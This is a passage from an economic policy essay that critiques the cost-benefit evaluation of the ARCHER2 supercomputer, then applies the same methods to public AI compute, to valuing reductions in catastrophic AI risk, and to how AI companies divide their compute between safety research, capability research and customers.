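The simulations support that view less strongly than they appear to. The spillover multiplier could not fall below 1.4 but could occasionally reach 30, a figure from a study of seven successful European projects. These lopsided limits raise the average multiplier in the simulations to about 7.8, compared with 4.6 in the central estimate. Much of the gap between £13.4 and £8.3 therefore comes from the shape of the distribution Herr chose. The range also assumes that the do-nothing baseline is correct.

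### What the users said

The division of research into three parts is based on what users told the evaluators. On average, they said 40 per cent of their work could go elsewhere. Herr uses the median answer, 35 per cent, which leaves 65 per cent dependent on ARCHER2.

There are reasons to doubt these answers. The survey had 201 respondents, while ARCHER2 had about 5,750 active accounts. The respondents did not pay for the machine, and Herr notes that helping the case for future funding was one possible benefit of taking part. The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. Three quarters of respondents strongly agreed that they could not do their work at all if neither ARCHER2 nor its predecessor existed, which is hard to reconcile with their saying that, on average, 40 per cent of it could go elsewhere. Herr tests a dependent share as low as 40 per cent to allow for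 exaggeration, and one as high as 90 per cent.

Repeating the central calculation with those shares, and leaving the other assumptions alone, gives a surprising result.

| Share of work that depends on ARCHER2 | Return per £1, including grants and spillovers | Net benefit, including grants and spillovers | Return per £1 on the machine, without spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £8.4 | £2.6 billion | £6.5 |
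| 65% (central) | £8.3 | £3.8 billion | £5.2 |
| 90% | £8.3 | £4.9 billion | £3.8 |

The headline return hardly changes, because the evaluation counts grants only for the research that depends on ARCHER2. When that share falls, the benefits and costs both fall. The ratio would have been almost the same if users had needed the machine much less, so £8.3 per £1 is not evidence that the research was additional. The net benefit is more informative, and it nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

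The return without spillovers rises as users need the machine less, because it includes the avoided cloud bill for work that could have been done elsewhere but almost nothing for work that could not have been done without the machine. This is a general weakness of avoided-cost measures, which leave out the uses of a shared facility that have no substitute, even though those uses are usually the main reason for building it. The spillover estimate is an attempt to include them, but it is much more uncertain.

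### A baseline that may not have worked

Keeping the old machine, ARCHER, looks like the more realistic baseline, but Herr warns that it may not have been possible. ARCHER was at the end of its life, and replacement parts might have been expensive or unavailable. The evaluation nevertheless assumes that ARCHER would have needed no new hardware and cost no more to run than ARCHER2, and puts the total cost at £56.5 million.

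If the old machine had needed another £20 million of repairs, the extra cost of choosing ARCHER2 would have fallen from £43 million to £23 million. The return on that extra cost, excluding spillovers and grants, would then have been £13.6 per £1 instead of Herr's £7.3. The more it would cost to keep a failing machine running, the higher the return on replacing it appears, which is why the Green Book calls for a fair account of what business as usual would cost.

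The benefits of the old machine are also partly guesswork. Herr assumes that academics would have filled it completely, leaving no time for companies. That assumption accounts for £75.5 million of the £314 million in extra benefits, excluding spillovers, and dropping it would lower the return from £7.3 to £5.5. The value of companies' access is also uncertain because no company gave the evaluators usable figures. They relied instead on evidence from a 2019 study, in which the reported profit increases came from just two firms.

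If the old machine could not have kept running, the realistic alternative was probably a different new one. The Green Book recommends that a shortlist include a "do minimum" option and a less ambitious version of the preferred one, which for a supercomputer could be a smaller machine. Suppose a £70 million machine would have produced £450 million of the £517 million in benefits. The last £30 million spent on ARCHER2 would then have produced £67 million in benefits, or about £2.2 per £1. That might still be worthwhile, but it is well below £5.2 or £7.3.

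Timing is part of the baseline too. The National Audit Office found that ARCHER2 opened 18 months late. It ranked 22nd in the world when it opened, but would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time in May 2020. Supercomputers often need replacing after about five years, so a delay shortens the period in which a machine is most valuable compared with its rivals.

The auditors also expected a gap of at least 13 months between ARCHER2's closure in November 2026 and the start of its replacement in December 2027. The gap is bad for researchers, but it is a rare chance to observe something close to the do-nothing baseline. UKRI could record how much work moves to the cloud, how much moves to other public machines and how much stops, then compare the results with what users predicted. This would be better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical situation, though still imperfect, because UKRI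 plans to fund a few extra systems to soften the effect and some researchers may postpone their work until the new machine opens.

That evidence would be valuable because the replacement will cost far more, up to £750 million to build and run for five years. There is little reason to expect benefits to grow in proportion to the cost, as they would have to do to reach the £3.9 billion implied by ARCHER2's return of £5.2 per pound spent. For example, £154 million of ARCHER2's benefits come from the higher earnings of researchers who trained on it and the extra tax they pay. Herr assumes that a smaller machine would have taught each of them the same skills, so a more expensive machine will not necessarily raise their earnings further.

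### Applying the method to AI computing

AI researchers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. ARCHER2 uses general-purpose processors, and much of its software would need substantial rewriting to run well on GPUs. Cloud providers already rent out GPUs, so users of a public AI computer could probably move a larger share of their work to the cloud than ARCHER2's users could. The case for such a computer would then depend less on research that could not otherwise happen and more on the price of renting.

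The AI Research Resource, a British programme of public supercomputers for AI, began with £250 million for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government plans to expand its original capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. An evaluation of the programme would need to ask AI researchers what they would have rented, from whom and with whose money. It should also check whether other public machines, company credits or Nvidia's gift would have met some of the demand. It should not assume without new evidence that the ARCHER2 finding, that only a tenth of the work would have gone to the cloud, applies here too.

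List prices are a poor guide to what a large buyer would pay, because a government that rents thousands of chips for several years can expect a discount from the price for a single hour. If ARCHER2's funders could have negotiated half the average list price, the avoided cost would fall from £188.9 million to about £92 million. The same discount would reduce the value of credits that cloud companies give in kind. A written quotation from a provider, made before the government decides to build, would be much stronger evidence than a list price.

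The price of compute may also change during the machine's life. The Green Book notes that computers have become cheaper relative to other goods, and it asks appraisers to include such changes when they are significant. Suppose a public AI computer costs £100 million to buy and run for five years, and renting the same compute would cost £30 million in the first year. If the rental price stays the same, renting costs £150 million and the public computer saves £50 million. If the price falls by 20 per cent a year, renting costs about £101 million and the saving almost disappears. A chip shortage would raise rental prices and so increase the saving.

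Idle time can remove the saving even if the price forecast is right. For example, a machine might cost £20 million a year and be able to supply 10 million chip-hours, when the market price is £3 an hour. If researchers use every hour and would otherwise have rented all of them, the machine saves £10 million a year. If they use only half, it avoids £15 million of rent and loses £5 million. It breaks even when researchers use two thirds of its time. The demand forecast therefore matters as much as the purchase price, and it usually comes from the people who want the machine.

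The main dispute over the EU's planned AI gigafactories is also about demand. These very large data centres would combine public and private money. Supporters expect European companies and researchers to fill them, while critics doubt there will be enough customers. EU Regulation 2026/150 caps public commitments to buy computing time at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, or €680 million for a gigafactory with €4 billion of infrastructure. Most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, so private investors would have a strong interest in getting the demand forecast right.

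The case for the public commitment is strongest when there would be enough customers but investors cannot be sure of them in advance, because a promise to buy computing time directly addresses that uncertainty. High demand alone is not enough to justify the commitment, since companies may then build the data centres without help. If customers are scarce, the commitment may well be what gets a gigafactory built, but much of the facility could stand idle.

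Additionality in this case is the change in the chance that a gigafactory gets built. Suppose a €4 billion project has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead without a €680 million public commitment and a 90 per cent chance with it. The expected extra investment is 30 per cent of €4 billion, or €1.2 billion. If the project also leads other companies to cancel €0.5 billion of data centres in Europe, the net addition is €0.7 billion, about the same as the public commitment. An announcement that the commitment had "unlocked" a €4 billion project would overstate its effect almost sixfold.

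## Putting a price on a lower chance of catastrophe

The largest avoided-cost claims for AI safety come from multiplying the fall in the chance of death by the number of people at risk and by a standard value for preventing one death. They rely on this calculation because nobody can say what a prevented disaster would have cost, whereas researchers who use a supercomputer can at least say what they would have rented without it.

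### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group would pay $10 million in total and have one fewer death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. This figure does not apply to saving a particular person from certain death.

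Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys and from people's choices, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs or what they will pay for a smoke detector. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. Most calculations about AI use a lower, round figure of $10 million.

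Suppose a disaster would kill all 70 million people in a country, and a safety scheme lowers the chance of it by one in a million. The scheme saves 70 lives in expectation, worth $700 million at $10 million each. It will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a tiny chance of saving the whole population.

American agencies no longer all use the method in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that EPA had stopped putting a money value on the deaths avoided by limits on ozone and fine particles, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. The research institute Resources for the Future replied, in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, that such analyses have always involved uncertainty. Leaving a benefit out of a dollar total counts it as zero, which is rarely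 the best estimate. But the estimates for air pollution draw on decades of health data, and there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

### Jones's calculation

The best-known estimate for AI is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones starts with a person who faces a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the catastrophe could come at any time in the next twenty years, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives $5,000 per person a year, or more than 5 per cent of GDP.

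That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If the money removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth paying only a tenth as much. Jones says the amount has to be adjusted for how well the spending works, and builds a model to do so.

In the model, a planner divides income between consumption and safety. The planner chooses the safety spending, x, that makes this total as large as possible:

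u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here y is income and u is the benefit people get from what they consume. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the value of the life people will have if they survive, and β reduces it slightly because it lies in the future. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a window of T years. The best level of spending satisfies

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V

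The left side is the benefit lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. The planner should keep spending until the two are equal.

The answer depends on the function that links spending to risk:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Jones sets the risk with no spending, δ₀, at 1 per cent and the share of it that spending can remove, φ, at one half. Jones then chooses the effectiveness of spending, α, so that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount lowers it below 0.5 per cent.

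Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person a year. With a ten-year window, a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Adjusting for this and discounting by about 1 per cent a year reduce the value to roughly 120 years of consumption.

The model then recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

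| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

A longer window lowers the yearly amount because the spending is spread over more years and because people alive today will have fewer years left to lose when the danger comes. The total still rises, from about 0.8 years of GDP with a five-year window to about two years of GDP with a twenty-year window.

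Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2 per cent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. None of the simulations gave any weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

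The 8.1 per cent is the average of the best amounts in 10 million simulated worlds, where the planner always knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one amount before it knows either. The simulations do not calculate the best amount for a government in that position, which could be higher or lower than the average.

### When the best amount is zero

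Jones gives an approximate test for when the planner should spend nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

At the baseline, the value of removing all the removable risk, W, is 0.6 years of GDP. The share of that risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, ξ, is one half, and T is ten years. The product of the three is 3, well above 1, so some spending is worthwhile in the model. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if spending were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

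A recommendation to spend nothing can therefore mean either that AI is nearly harmless or that it is dangerous and spending does not make it safer. A government can relax in the first case, but in the second it should look for another way to reduce the danger, such as delaying the most dangerous systems.

### Checking the bill

The recommended amounts are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. On the baseline assumptions, smaller programmes achieve more per dollar but still cost more than they are worth:

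| Spending each year for ten years | Total cost per person | Remaining risk | Value of the reduction at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | 0.97% | $3,300 |
| 5% of GDP | $42,500 | 0.85% | $14,600 |
| 15.8% of GDP | $134,300 | 0.67% | $33,300 |

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but in effect counts only one year of what people give up, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption while treating the whole decade as a single period. Jones used the same set-up in slides from August 2025.

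If the cost also covers ten years, T drops out of the test for zero spending. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so removing half of it is worth 0.3 years but costs a full year. With the same correction and Jones's ranges for the assumptions, some spending would be worthwhile in roughly 15 per cent of the simulations instead of 67 per cent.

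Jones's baseline assumptions therefore do not support the headline result, but safety spending could still be justified if the risk were larger or the spending more effective. Larger risk estimates are easy to find. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a risk of 5 per cent over the decade and the other baseline values unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

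Critics of that survey, however, object that its questions adopt the perspective of people already worried about extinction. The economist Danial Lashkari quotes them in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?"*, his conference comments on the paper, and also lists framing and overconfidence among the biases that could affect such forecasts.

Spending could plausibly be more effective than the baseline assumes, especially the first few billion dollars. In the baseline, the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the hundred-billionth. Jones also offers a rougher rule in which a 1 per cent increase in safety spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level, so early spending accounts for much more of the reduction. This rule gives spending of 1.8 per cent of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180). Counting the cost over ten years reduces that to 0.18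 per cent, or about $56 billion a year.

Even $56 billion is far more than anyone spends. A New York Times column, which DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing* in 2025, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in the previous year. Spending has grown since then, but Nvidia's pledge to British researchers, one of the larger recent additions, is worth only $50 million a year. So the corrected model can support either no spending or hundreds of times the current amount, depending on how much good the first dollars do, which nobody has measured.

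### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

The comparison supports less than it first appears to, because the 4 per cent was lost from roughly one year's output, while the model recommends spending every year for a decade. Giving up 4 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a 0.3 per cent risk is proportionate to giving up about 13 per cent to avoid a 1 per cent risk. Spread over ten years, that supports spending 1.3 per cent a year, and only if the spending removes the whole risk.

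The baseline is also a problem, because the 0.3 per cent mortality occurred even though people took precautions. We can't tell what the lost output bought without knowing how many more people would have died otherwise. At today's GDP per person, 4 per cent is $3,400. If precautions lowered mortality from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, Americans gave up $680,000 for each life saved. If they lowered it only from 0.35 to 0.3 per cent, the figure was $6.8 million. Illness and broken supply chains also reduced output, so people did not choose to give up all of it for safety. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think the 4 per cent was the right amount.

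Supporters of the comparison can reply that 4 per cent was too low. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) calculated that society should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid all the pandemic's deaths at a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent, and 41 per cent at a rate of 0.81 per cent. Their basic formula calculates this share by multiplying the mortality rate by the value of a year of life and by the years of life the victims had left. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, while an extinction would also kill the young, so the same formula gives a higher value for each death that AI might cause.

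But the larger figures in this reply come from the value of a life, which was already the basis of the main argument. What people did during the pandemic adds little to them, so the reply is no longer an appeal to experience.

Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting or preventing climate damage, where trends are more predictable and the possible catastrophes more concrete than in AI. By that standard, spending 1 per cent of GDP on AI safety would be large but not unheard of. Unlike climate policy, though, AI safety would still need a list of things to buy.

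### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same value of life but start from a specific package of measures. Some longtermists, who give great weight to how well humanity's long-term future goes, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing extinction because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices that no democracy would accept, made by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They think the ordinary rules that governments use for road safety are enough to justify more spending.

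They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if it is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

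The next premise is that the US government could lower the risk at a known cost. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years, on the basis of these items:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, including vaccines and protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Enforcing the treaty against biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
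| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

They then assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend this, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit everything we know about our own. The package has to prevent a catastrophe in one in every thousand of these worlds, which they consider a low bar.

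Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year. This leaves $646 billion, still well above $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

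These figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The arithmetic is sound, and the choices of discount rate and value of life favour sceptics. The weak premise is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much, and the benefit would shrink to about $29 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package includes measures against pandemics, where governments know more about what works, so it is reasonable to expect a larger reduction from it. But the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on one judgement. The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful, as they acknowledge, because the greatest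 danger from AI may be more than a decade away.

A second argument for the pandemic measures avoids most of these doubts. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the risk is about 1 per cent a year. Reducing it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no equivalent argument for AI safety, because there has been no AI disaster on that scale from which to estimate a frequency or a cost.

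### Small private risks and large shared ones

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks to individuals. EPA says its rules typically change the risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is at the top of that range, and a 1 per cent risk that falls within a single year is ten times higher.

Willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with the size of the risk. A worker who accepts $1,000 less pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk will not necessarily give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, and may not have that much. In Hall and colleagues' estimates for Covid-19, the higher mortality rate was 84 per cent above the lower one, but willingness to pay was only 46 per cent higher. Simply multiplying $10 million by 1 per cent ignores this effect, whereas Jones's model accounts for it because each further cut in consumption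 hurts more than the last.

In the other direction, the paper *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* notes that people should be willing to pay much more than the standard value to avoid certain or highly probable death. Money is of little use to someone who is about to die. This matters for risks of 30 or 50 per cent, but at 1 per cent the limit on what people can afford probably matters more.

Some of the values come from surveys. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) points out that respondents often barely change the amount they say they would pay when the size of the risk reduction changes, possibly because the reductions are too small to mean much to them. If people would pay about the same for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 as for one of 1 in 100,000, the estimated value of a life differs about tenfold depending on which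 reduction the survey asked about.

Critics also doubt that the loss of everyone equals the sum of individual losses. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) tests this against US spending on defence against asteroids, another shared extinction risk. Chevalier roughly estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

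Low spending on asteroid defence can have several explanations, as Chevalier says. People may care less about extinction than the sum of individual risks implies, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Surveys give the second explanation some support, since 60 per cent of Americans said asteroid defence should be among NASA's top priorities. Underspending on asteroids also doesn't mean that a government should underspend on AI. But the asteroid figure is probably a better forecast of what governments will pay than the official value of life.

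*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich's review of studies of how people weigh such risks, found more evidence against than for a preference for avoiding many deaths at once over the same number spread out. Some people hold that view and therefore think the sum is too low. Extinction may be a special case. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with the death of nearly everyone, rose from 23 to 50 per cent when researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. Jones's result also rises steeply if the calculation counts future people, but a finance ministry that uses the ordinary value of a statistical life has no standard figure for them.

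### Benefits in other countries

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion figure covers only American lives, so it understates the worldwide value of a measure that protects everyone equally. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so such a measure saves about 24 lives abroad for each one in the United States.

Counting the benefits to other countries can decide whether a joint scheme goes ahead. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would gain $646 billion, too little to justify paying for the measure alone. If other countries together gain another $646 billion, the total benefit is $1.29 trillion, and every country can gain by splitting the cost. A cost-benefit analysis that counted only national benefits would reject the measure in every country.

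A country that pays for research to prevent extinction cannot keep the benefit at home, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier contrasts this with Covid-19, where people who stayed at home protected themselves most and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Chevalier also warns that if the United States slows AI development to make it safer, other countries may speed up to take advantage, which would cancel part of the gain. A national total that ignores this reaction would then overstate the benefit, even though it leaves out foreign lives.

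### From a total to a programme

Showing that a country should spend a large sum on reducing a risk does not show that any particular programme is worth funding. In Shulman and Thornley's package, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, or about 3 per cent of the total cost. If the measures against pandemics and nuclear war produced the whole 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, the package would pass its cost-benefit test even if the $10 billion for AI achieved nothing.

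Adding up the effects of separate programmes can also overstate their combined effect. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10 per cent risk that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent risk that it then causes an existential catastrophe, which together make a risk of 1 per cent. Halving either risk alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but halving both removes only 0.75. If two funders each claim 0.5 points for their own programme, their claims add up to more than the programmes achieve together.

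Jones suggests that the money should go toward more safety research, a slower pace of development or a focus on narrower AI systems, but he is no more specific. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper at the conference, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. If so, most of the cost of safety is the lost benefit of better AI, and the size of a research budget is a poor measure of it. Lashkari similarly doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI.

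Some safety work may increase the risk. When the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* used Jones's paper to argue for spending over a thousand times more, a commenter replied that many people in the field accuse each other of making the danger worse. A programme that raises the risk by 0.01 points has a negative value, and the more a government values each life, the more harm it should count against that programme.

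Supporters have a good answer when budgets are small. A government that has funded almost nothing can start with the most promising projects, which are likely to be much better than the average project in a $310 billion programme. It can do so before it knows how to spend the full amount well. But that is a reason to judge the first projects on their own evidence, including whether the researchers and chips they need would have been used for safety work anyway.

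## What safety research displaces inside an AI company

When an AI company uses chips for safety research, the true cost is the opportunity cost, meaning the capability research or serving of customers that the chips would otherwise have supported. Company accounts don't show this because a chip costs the same whatever it is used for.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, and had revenue of $16.29 billion. That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of customer compute. If Anthropic had moved 1 per cent of its total compute from serving customers to safety research, its accounts would have shown $90 million of safety spending, but at that average rate it would have lost about $610 million in revenue.

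The real loss would probably be smaller, since a company can turn away its least valuable business first, but it would not be zero, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. If the chips came from capability research instead, the company would lose no revenue at the time, but its next model would be later or weaker, a loss that is harder to value. Using chips that would otherwise sit idle costs almost nothing.

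### What a share of compute leaves out

Companies and policymakers usually describe safety effort as a share of compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic proposed regular reporting of how companies divide their compute and gave its own figures. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out.

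Training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. If July's 6 per cent share of research compute was typical, safety work took roughly 4 per cent of the total. Compute share is an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips.

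The share also doesn't show what the chips would otherwise have been used for. Suppose two companies each put 5 per cent of their chips into safety research. One had spare chips that month, so it gave up no revenue. The other turned away customers who would have paid $50 million to use those chips.

The share of resources a company devotes to safety does not measure how much safety work a requirement adds. A legal minimum of 5 per cent would add one percentage point at a company that already devotes 4 per cent to safety, and nothing at one that devotes 6 per cent.

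### Earlier pledges

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by then, its share of the total would fall as the company grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the pledged compute would be about 2 per cent of the total after two years.

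OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the compute it had been promised.

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover salaries as well as chips but not the compute used to serve customers, so a third of them is not comparable with a fifth of all compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, includes monitoring and independent audits but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

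### A minimum for customers and a minimum for safety

The most detailed recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In its example, the US government would require leading AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent to do safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. The group is confident that aggressive measures of this kind would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

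The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow down. It also creates a loophole, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. To close it, the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with access similar to senior employees' would check how the companies used their chips.

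The group expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so its safety minimum relies on publication. A company that used the safety allocation to improve its products would pay for all the compute but have to share the results with every competitor. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's most advanced systems, because publishing the code would reveal trade secrets. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.

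### Two ways to pay for more safety research

A minimum share for safety research leaves open whether the extra compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options. Its model starts with a company that puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers.

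The company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Capability research then stops, which frees half of the company's chips. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and it grows with capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

If the chips for extra safety research come from customers' share, every new capability still arrives on time, but customers get less service until the 18 months are over. If the chips come from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous capability arrives. In Gan's calibration, a point taken from capability research therefore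 removes 25 per cent more danger than a point taken from customers.

Delay may also postpone customers' use of the chips that capability research leaves behind when it ends, and this effect decides the comparison. If customers can use all of those chips at once, their share of compute jumps to 95 per cent, and every month of delay postpones that gain. If they can't use any of them, their share stays at 45 per cent and they lose much less from delay. The table gives the reduction in accumulated danger for each unit of lost service, on Gan's scale.

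| Use of the freed chips | Customers pay | Capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all of them | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers costs less than taking it from capability research in the first row, but more in the second. The cheaper source changes when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all compute after capability research ends.

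### What 11.5 per cent of services buys

Gan caps customers' loss of service at 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. In the model, the value of service grows with the square root of the compute customers receive, so each additional chip adds less value than the one before. Customers can therefore give up 22 per cent of their compute, from 45 to 35.2 per cent of the total, and lose only 11.5 per cent of the value. The freed chips raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent.

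Gan assumes that half of the company's original learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling the safety share would then raise total learning by about 36 per cent.

The timing of the research matters almost as much as the amount. In Gan's best schedule, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share falls to 5 per cent by the time capability reaches its halfway point. Early research protects against more of the danger ahead. The service it displaces is also less valuable, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

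| Safety research | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of compute throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Same cost to customers, but concentrated early | 51% | 14% |

At this budget, letting the company also cut capability research lowers the 51 per cent figure by less than one percentage point, even when customers can't use the freed chips.

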